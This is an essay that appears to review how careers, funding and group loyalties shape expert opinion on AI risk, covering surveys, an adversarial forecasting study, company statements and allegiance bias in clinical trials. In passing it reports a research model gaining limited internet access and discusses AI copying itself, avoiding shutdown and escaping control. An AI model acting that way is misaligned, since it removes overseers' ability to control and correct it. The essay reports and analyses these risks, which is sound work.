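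O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions left little room for other ideas of risk. The objection is fair, but each team asked a question that suited its own view of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues are social scientists who study science and technology. They conclude that AI is much more of a "normal" technology than public debate suggests, and they offer the 3% as a corrective to the focus of AI safety. Their question asked for a single worry, which makes any unlikely danger look unimportant, however serious it would be.

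The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* from February 2026, 59 people who had attended a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A comment on the survey points out that AI ethicists who worry about present harms are unlikely to go to such a summit. In the other direction, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential.

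### Company laboratories and universities

The clearest recent comparison of researchers by employer comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would take over the work of developing AI. Seven worked at frontier laboratories (the companies building the most advanced models), four had left one, and nine were academics. Most of those at the laboratories saw a clear path to automating AI development through gradual improvement, while the academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas.

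In Field's earlier survey, people in industry had little faith in existing methods. But that category covered engineers and researchers at any company, so the real division may be between the frontier laboratories and everyone else. Those who believed in progress again tended to be more worried. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the least concerned were mostly academics.

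The interviewees gave several explanations for the division:

- Selection: "deep believers" leave universities to join the laboratories.
- Pressure at universities: a doctoral student said that anyone who raises such scenarios risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
- Pressure at companies: some sceptics said that laboratories exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors.
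- Experience: a former laboratory researcher said that people on the inside had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false.

If experience is the main reason, the laboratories' optimism deserves extra weight, because it rests on evidence that outsiders lack. The other three reasons would justify giving one side's opinion less weight, but not always the same side's. The academics' caution may be as much a habit of their community as the laboratories' confidence is. AAAI describes how AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and left it to philosophers, after several periods in which AI failed to deliver what they had promised.

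The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. Not everyone held the view that their employer would suggest. One professor, for example, saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a doctoral student. The four people who had left frontier laboratories had mixed opinions. Leaving may have freed them to disagree, or some may have left because they already disagreed.

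### What the optimists and pessimists disagree about

If opponents in the debate over extinction held different values or relied on different facts about today's systems, school loyalty would be a less likely explanation for their disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to look for the source of the disagreement in Lex Fridman podcast interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately split the guests' arguments into conclusions and premises, and a third combined the results, producing 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

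People who disagree about existential risk usually hold views that really conflict. There were 87 optimistic conclusions on the subject and 106 pessimistic ones, which form 9,182 pairs after excluding 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified 82% of these pairs as real conflicts, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% of pairs about human relationships.

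The models then looked for root differences, which would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments about extinction and how often it was the root of a difference. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root differences |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and their effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
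| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun, for example, disagrees with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones, as spam filters do. Yampolskiy argues that a system that keeps modifying itself can never be guaranteed safe, and that humanity would not get a second chance.

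Some of the disagreement about danger is about capability. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and their results do not rule out loyalty as a motive. Nobody can yet check a causal claim about a machine that does not exist, so people have to rely on the assumptions they learned in their professional training. A speaker with an ulterior motive would also be more likely to offer a forecast than to admit the motive.

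The method also has limits. The podcast's host chose the guests, who included business leaders as well as researchers. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent. For about three-quarters of all the conclusions, the models filled in at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers.

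### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The aim was to keep them from ignoring each other's best arguments. For the study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts in relevant subjects. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them.

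Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimates were as follows:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
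|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

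The groups had moved only slightly closer, and not always because of the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. This reluctance to change views is not unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

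Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. People with consistent estimates can expect to learn only so much from a crux, because their estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a reassuring event at 20%. If the event would lower the estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, its absence has to raise it to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The more likely outcome, that the event doesn't happen, therefore changes the estimate by less than five percentage points.

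The question expected to do most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%. The concerned group would learn most from progress in keeping AI aligned with human aims, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

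Most of the sceptics were not AI researchers, so they had no school of AI to defend, yet their first median estimate was 250 times lower than the concerned group's. People can evidently disagree this much without any rivalry between AI schools. But the superforecasters did have professional habits, such as starting from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and distrusting arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction.

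The two groups expected powerful AI by 2100 with almost equal confidence, so general doubts about capability can't explain their disagreement over danger. Field's survey is consistent with this, because it asked whether existing methods could produce AGI, not whether any method would do so by 2100. The groups disagreed more about when AI would surpass people in every respect, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

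For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. People might follow their peers out of loyalty, or they might sensibly trust their peers' judgement and assume they had seen new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but they could not tell the two apart.

### Which came first, the field or the belief?

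A survey of working researchers could give the same result whether a field attracts people who already think AI is dangerous or persuades them after they join. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 students believe AI is dangerous. If 30 of them and 10 of the other 800 become safety researchers, 75% of the new researchers will think AI is dangerous, although nobody has changed their mind. If students instead choose their field without regard to danger, 8 believers and 32 others might join. If 22 of the others then adopt their colleagues' view, the figure will again be 75%, but more than half of the recruits will have changed their minds after joining.

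To separate the two, a study would have to survey students before they choose a field and again some years later, including students who considered the field but chose another. Even then, a change of mind after joining would not prove loyalty, because it could come from what the person learned there.

Opinions can shift much faster than people change fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would reach a high, human-like level of ability. The median year researchers gave for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The second survey covered more conferences, which may explain some of the change. But the release of ChatGPT between the surveys is a likelier explanation than a sudden change in researchers' loyalties.

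Hinton's career also doesn't fit the simple explanation that researchers choose a field because of their views on its danger. He worked on neural networks for decades before he began to warn about them. His work in the field can't have determined his view either, because LeCun, who trained in his laboratory, is not worried.

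## How do money and careers bear on today's disputes?

Several of the best-known people in the disputes over AI now lead organisations that will do better if others believe them. LeCun says language models are a dead end, and his company is building an alternative. Bengio warns that AI agents may escape human control, and his non-profit laboratory is working on a system to prevent this. The heads of the largest AI companies and many of their critics are in a similar position. Most of them, though, held their beliefs before money depended on them.

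### Diagnoses and remedies

The table lists some prominent claims, the remedy each speaker offers, and what the speaker stands to gain. The last column gives an early public statement of the view, although the speaker may have held it for longer. The speakers include Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who criticises both the AI companies and the people who fear extinction.

| Speaker | Claim | Remedy | Stake | View stated by |
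|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Language models will not reach human-level intelligence | World models | AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 | 2022 |
| LeCun | Fears of extinction are unfounded | Ordinary safety standards | Freedom to develop AI, first at Facebook and now at AMI Labs | 2019 |
| Bengio | AI agents may escape human control | An AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own | LawZero, founded in 2025 with about $30 million in donations | 2023 |
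| Marcus | Neural networks alone will not reason reliably | Hybrids of networks and symbols | Books, a newsletter and his reputation | 2001 |
| Altman | Superhuman AI could end humanity | Careful companies build it, with government oversight | OpenAI, founded in December 2015 | February 2015 |
| Amodei | AI could cause serious accidents, and later catastrophe | A company that competes on safety | Anthropic, founded in 2021 | 2016 |
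| Safety researchers | Advanced AI may pursue harmful goals | More safety research and slower development | Jobs and grants, many of them from a few donors | 2000s, by a few writers |
| Jordan | Superintelligence is science fiction | Study AI as an economic and social phenomenon | A research chair in markets and learning | 2019 |

Anyone who sincerely thought language models were a dead end would work on something else, and would need money to do it. So when a critic of language models raises money for an alternative, that is weak evidence of a corrupt motive. It would be more suspicious if the criticism had begun only after the money arrived.

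### Did the belief come before the money?

LeCun's doubts about language models pass this test easily. He has spent decades promoting designs loosely inspired by the brain, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In February 2022, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* asked whether human-level AI required only more data and bigger models, and presented his alternative. In June he published a long position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

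His proposal centres on a system that learns by watching video. It turns two consecutive segments into abstract summaries and learns to predict the second summary from the first. The summaries can leave out unpredictable details. A driver, for example, has to anticipate what other cars will do, but not where every leaf on a roadside tree will be. An empty summary would be the easiest to predict, so the training also rewards summaries that preserve information about the video. In 2022 Meta described this as a long-term project "with no guarantees of success".

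The view did LeCun little harm then, since his employer was publicising it. It became more awkward as Meta invested in Llama, its own series of large language models, whose development he oversaw as head of the research group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an interview from May 2025 in which he said that reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models was "just not going to happen". He was also advising researchers not to work on language models.

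That November, he told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he was leaving (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that he was in talks with investors less than a month after announcing his departure. So he was already this certain before he had a company to promote.

LeCun's lack of concern about extinction is harder to separate from his interests. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They reasoned that AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it doesn't need a survival instinct and will pursue whatever goals people give it. LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist when Scientific American published the essay. Facebook had reason to welcome that message, as AMI does now.

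He has never held this view when it was against his employer's interests, so the order of events can't rule out that those interests influenced him, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Safety researchers reply to it with instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on would help a system pursue almost any goal, whether or not the system had evolved.

Some of LeCun's recent claims are more directly commercial. In June 2026 he called Elon Musk's company xAI "kind of a failure" and said that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, pointed out that he was also selling the alternative. His company, AMI, was already competing with these laboratories for investors and staff, so his opinion of their finances deserves less trust than his much older opinion of their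 methods.

Bengio and Hinton also stated their fears before they had anything to gain from them. Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems in March 2023, more than two years before he founded LawZero. The laboratory is developing what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals, and could check whether another system's planned action is dangerous. LawZero is a non-profit that started with about a thirtieth of AMI's money, but it still has to persuade donors that the danger is serious.

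Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company. He gave up a salary and has no competing product. But he was 75 and already thinking of retirement, so he had less to lose by leaving than a young employee would have had.

The heads of the companies also raised concerns about AI risk early. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. Amodei was at Google when he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper about accidents caused by badly designed AI. He and six other OpenAI employees later left to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said that the founders had not trusted OpenAI's leaders to take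 safety seriously, and some added that Altman and Amodei also disliked working together.

These dates are better evidence that the warnings are sincere than that the proposed remedy is right. A person can have good reasons to believe that AI is dangerous and still be too easily persuaded that the safest response is to build it while leading a very valuable company. It is therefore worth considering a speaker's stake in the warning separately from their stake in the remedy.

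Asking whether people held a view before it paid is a poor test of sincerity for safety researchers as a group. A few writers warned about superintelligence in the 2000s, when almost nobody would pay them to. Most people now in the field joined after it could offer them careers, so the founders' sincerity is little evidence that they are sincere too.

### How investors select believers

Investors can change which opinions the public hears without changing any expert's mind. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that world models will overtake language models within a decade, and their answers are 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 60%, an average of 23.5%. The researcher who says 60% is the most likely to leave a good job to start a company, and will make the most convincing pitch. With an investor's money, this researcher can hire staff, speak at conferences and give interviews.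 Journalists then hear the 60% estimate from a sincere, well-qualified expert and don't hear the other nine estimates.

The investors need not share the founder's confidence. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money. The investors therefore bought 1.03/4.53 of the company, or about 23%. Suppose they thought AMI would be worth $100 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Leaving aside the long wait and any shares that AMI sells later, they would break even if the chance of success were only 4.5%:

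0.045 × 23% of $100 billion ≈ $1.03 billion

An investor could reasonably invest in AMI while thinking that LeCun is probably wrong. Nvidia, an AMI investor, also sells chips to the companies whose approach LeCun rejects, so it can profit whichever school wins. AMI's billion dollars therefore shows that investors consider world models worth a gamble, but it is poor evidence that language models have reached their limit.

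The same process affects people who fear AI. Someone who thinks it is dangerous and should be built carefully can offer investors a product, while someone who thinks nobody should build it has to rely on donations. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but people who believed that any such company would make things worse presumably did not apply. The result is a company full of sincere people who agree that the danger is real and that their work is part of the answer.

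Money may have more influence later, when a founder has doubts. LeCun could have changed his mind about language models at Meta with some embarrassment, but at AMI he would have to explain the change to investors and to everyone he has hired. He has since exempted mathematics and software from his criticism of current AI, but this doesn't threaten AMI's plan to build world models for industry, which Constantin (2026) describes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

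### Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about their products to make them seem powerful. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes this case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He argues that AI companies need enormous investments, which only an enormously powerful technology could justify. An investor who hears that AI could end civilisation may conclude that it can also handle routine office work such as email. Serazio thinks warnings can be true and still help to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it, and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

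Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 seems to support him. Its prospectus, the document describing the company to potential investors, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the company still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such offering ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But American companies must tell investors about serious risks and may be sued if they don't. Anthropic would therefore have had to mention the danger if it believed in it, whether the warning attracted investors or put them off. The offering shows that investors were willing to buy despite the warning.

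Serazio's own research suggests otherwise. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The companies showed people using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. In paid advertising, then, they try to make AI look helpful and ordinary. Warnings might still impress investors, who want different things from a product than its users do, but Serazio's only evidence of this is the large sums investors have spent.

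A second version of the charge is that large companies might exaggerate the danger of AI to get safety rules that keep out competitors. Such rules often cost about the same for every company, so they burden small ones more. A review that costs $10 million adds 0.1% to the expenses of a company that spends $10 billion a year, and 20% to those of a company that spends $50 million.

The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is one example. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter urging Washington not to restrict them, and more than 100 companies signed it. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is critical of both AI alarm and talk of a race with China, noted that Anthropic was "conspicuously absent". Cheap Chinese open-weight models were winning business customers at the time, so Anthropic stood to gain from restrictions. It also had a safety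 reason not to sign, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The signatories had interests too; Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if more organisations run their own models.

If the warnings are marketing, they have been expensive, because a reputation for dangerous products can evidently lead a government to take them off the market. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restrictions lasted until 30 June. Ten days before they began, an executive order had set up government reviews of new models. The Internet Governance Project thinks the order was a response to Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, which Anthropic had publicised as a danger.

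OpenAI also gave up some work in the name of safety. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted only eleven days, and the company could expect some credit for it. But announcing it was poor advertising, because it drew attention to a failure of OpenAI's own security when its agents had already caused public alarm.

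LeCun called the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable, but he had no sales figures to support this. He attributes the warnings to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and regards AI as a major danger. He told Forlini that its followers in the laboratories suffer from "paranoia". He therefore regards the warnings as sincere, if deluded, and if he is right, they can't also be a cynical sales trick.

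Political spending gives a better idea of what some company leaders want. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund created to discourage politicians from regulating AI. It began with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman had spent years warning about AI, but Brockman, his company's president, used his own money to back opponents of new rules. Anthropic backed an opposing fund, Public First, which gave $3 million to support the election of Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws.

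The two companies therefore can't have been following a single plan to frighten governments into protecting them. Anthropic's spending fits such a plan better than Brockman's does, but it also fits a sincere belief in regulation. The warnings may have helped both companies attract investors. There is little evidence that this was their purpose, and the early dates in the table count against that idea.

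### What company staff signed

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public warning about their own work. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

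Signing the statement was only a limited act of rebellion, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it too. The signatories did not ask any company to stop, or offer to stop work themselves. They wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, which may well be true but also gives everyone an excuse not to try. An agreement to slow the whole industry would also preserve the current leaders' advantage. Signing therefore required little sacrifice from an employee, so the signatures are good evidence of what these people believe but don't show much about what they would give up.

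The Internet Governance Project adds that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, although Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. The two policies are hard to combine, but a government might want an agreement and also some advantage while negotiating it.

Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI staff objected so strongly to Brockman's political donations that he withdrew $25 million. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their own money to funds that support AI safety laws. Those laws would regulate their employers, so the donors were probably not trying to advertise their employers' products.

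Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his September warning about extinction. In the days after the warning, the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan said that young people who resign know they will attract attention, and that they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. He also described many employees of these companies as naive people who had never done real engineering.

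The point about attention is fair, since few people had heard of Coxon before he resigned. The point about stock options could equally support him, because any stake he kept in Anthropic would lose value if his warning led governments to restrict the company or frightened investors away. Jordan's description of the staff does not fit him well. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, points out that Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years.

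### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a very mixed group published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

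The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), said that the center had "joined" a coalition, but its newsletter later acknowledged that it had led the effort. More than 1,000 people signed. Their interests differed widely:

- **Competitors and suppliers.** Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, runs the hardware company Extropic.
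- **Safety organisations.** Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute. Groups like theirs compete with Anthropic for talented recruits and for the right to speak for AI safety.
- **Writers.** The novelist Joanne Harris and the head of the Authors Guild signed. Many writers object to AI companies using their books as training data.
- **Sceptics of current methods.** Marcus signed, although he does not expect AI to kill everyone. So did Paul Rosenbloom, who helped to create Soar, a well-known system in the symbolic tradition.
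- **Academics in other fields.** The psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze had no obvious financial stake.

No single interest can explain the whole list. If Anthropic lost ground, Babuschkin might gain customers, but Scholze would gain nothing obvious. Verdon and Tegmark want opposite things from AI policy. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

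The coalition's breadth is less impressive as evidence that Anthropic is unsafe, because people could sign for incompatible reasons. An opponent of regulation could object to Anthropic's lobbying for rules, while a safety researcher could object that it wanted the rules to be weak. Most signatories also had no special knowledge of the company's safety work. The statement's most useful claims were those readers could check for themselves. One was that Anthropic had weakened its pledges, which the Center for AI Safety supported by pointing out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

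The statement acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were in the same race, but singled out Anthropic because the company presents itself as the safe one. This is a reasonable complaint about hypocrisy, but it gives an advantage to any competitor that promised less. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too. Investors seem to have paid little attention to the dispute at first. At the end of the first day Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion, 17% more than its initial valuation, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion.

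Some of the other critics Nolan quotes also have an interest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. He co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and it will have more influence if people stop trusting the companies to judge themselves.

### Donors, grants and computers

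Safety researchers who avoid company money often depend on philanthropy. LeCun complained to Forlini that many of them "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation that paid for the eight-week debate between sceptics and concerned experts. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

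A family connection does not show what anyone believes, and Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist. But LeCun has identified a weakness in the field. If a few like-minded donors pay for much of the research, a researcher who concludes that the danger is small may have trouble getting another grant. This can happen even if donors don't demand a particular result, because they may prefer applicants who think the problem is important, just as AMI's investors preferred someone who believed in world models. Still, many of the safety community's best-known members signed the November statement, so these connections have not kept the community loyal to Anthropic.

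Academic critics face similar pressures. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026), four social scientists write that from 2023, to get money, researchers and charities suddenly had to present their work as contributing to AI or criticising it. They give no figures for how common this was. If they are right, alarm and scepticism about AI can both help researchers win grants, and those who think AI has little to do with their subject are the least likely to get one.

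Vertesi and colleagues argue that debates about what AI is, or how safe it is, act as decoys, occupying critics while the companies and their investors go on gathering wealth and power. They want researchers to study those networks of money and power instead, which is what sociologists and scholars of communication already do. Serazio, who thinks that stories about technology matter as much as the technology itself, likewise refers readers to his own book on the subject. A professional interest in the conclusion doesn't make either argument wrong, and the sums involved are tiny compared with a share offering. But a grant or a successful book can matter as much to an academic's career as a funding round does to a founder's.

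Like the builders, these critics held their views before their present incentives arose. Jordan now heads a new chair in "markets and learning" at Inria, a French research institute, where he studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon, but he was already publishing articles along these lines in 2019. Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the mind needs symbols as well as networks, long before large language models existed. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he writes that Altman bet his entire company on scaling and was wrong. Marcus has defended much the same position for a quarter of a century, so giving it up would be embarrassing even if nobody paid him to hold it.

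Computing power gives academics another stake in the dispute. Few universities can afford to train the largest models. If scale matters most, their researchers will be left to study systems that companies build. A new idea that works on small machines would bring them back to the front of the field, so they have a reason to hope that scaling will fail, as well as a professional habit of looking for new ideas. Those who need more computing power may have to rely on an organisation with its own interests, such as an AI company that offers access to its models or the Center for AI Safety, which runs a computing cluster. Researchers who want to avoid both can experiment on smaller models, but then have to show that the results hold for the large ones the public is asking about.

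## How large is the bias where it has been measured?

An expert with a stake in a dispute has a reason to lean one way, but that doesn't show how far they lean. The size of the bias can't be measured from the history of AI, because nobody can rerun the perceptron dispute with neutral researchers. Reviewers in psychotherapy and medicine can estimate it by sorting thousands of similar trials by the researchers' loyalties or by who paid for the work. In machine learning, people can rerun a published comparison and give the older method a fair chance. The best-supported estimates from psychotherapy and medicine are moderate, while some from machine learning are much larger.

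### Researchers who test their own therapy

Psychotherapy researchers often run trials that compare a therapy they strongly favour with another. The allegiance effect is the tendency of such trials to favour the therapy the researcher prefers. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. They rated each researcher's allegiance from the researcher's publications, and also used ratings by close colleagues and by the researchers themselves. Together, the three ratings explained 69% of the variance between studies in how well one treatment did against the other.

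Later work points to a much smaller effect. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many trials, and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome. Squaring that correlation shows that allegiance explains about 7% of the variance in outcomes.

A correlation of 0.262 between researchers' allegiance and trial results is large enough to matter. Suppose two therapies are equally good and 100 trials compare them, half run by supporters of each. If every trial has a winner and allegiance has no effect, the researchers' preferred therapy should win about 50 times. With a correlation of r, it wins 50 + 50r times, so a correlation of 0.262 means about 63 wins. The 69% of variance reported in 1999 corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, or about 92 wins.

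The older figure comes from only 29 studies, and the people who rated allegiance may have known how the trials turned out. A researcher whose therapy has just done well in a trial may well feel more loyal to it. On the other hand, rating allegiance from publications alone is crude, and crude measurement usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so the true figure could be somewhat above 7%. Munder and colleagues also found that the size of the effect varied with whether the reviewers themselves believed in allegiance bias, so reviewers' own beliefs may also bias research on allegiance.

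The correlation could arise without bias. Researchers may prefer a therapy because they have seen it work, and it may then do better in their trials because it is the better therapy. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* therefore distinguishes a possible confound, which merely accompanies the result, from a proved cause.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether allegiance predicts results only because researchers prefer the better treatment. They used studies comparing versions of trauma-focused therapy, which work about equally well for post-traumatic stress disorder, so under that explanation allegiance should have predicted nothing. In 29 comparisons from 20 studies, it still explained 12% of the variance, equivalent to about 67 wins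 in 100 for the favoured treatment. This is good evidence that preference affects results, although the outcomes differed little to begin with, so 12% of the variance is a small amount of benefit. The team also inferred allegiance from the published reports, which researchers normally finish after they know the results, so the results may have shaped the preferences expressed there.

Such an effect can arise without cheating. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists poor training of therapists, the investigator's enthusiasm and failure to publish disappointing results among the possible causes. Researchers can also test a weakened version of a rival therapy. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a 2025 review of humanistic therapy, found that many of the researchers who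 tested it favoured another treatment, and that many trials used a version that was not a genuine course of treatment. One remedy is for supporters of each therapy to plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

### Who paid for the trial

Most reports of medical trials declare their funding, which makes money easier to trace than loyalty. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on the subject. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compare more than 8,000 trials. The table gives risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in industry-sponsored studies as in other studies.

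| Finding | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

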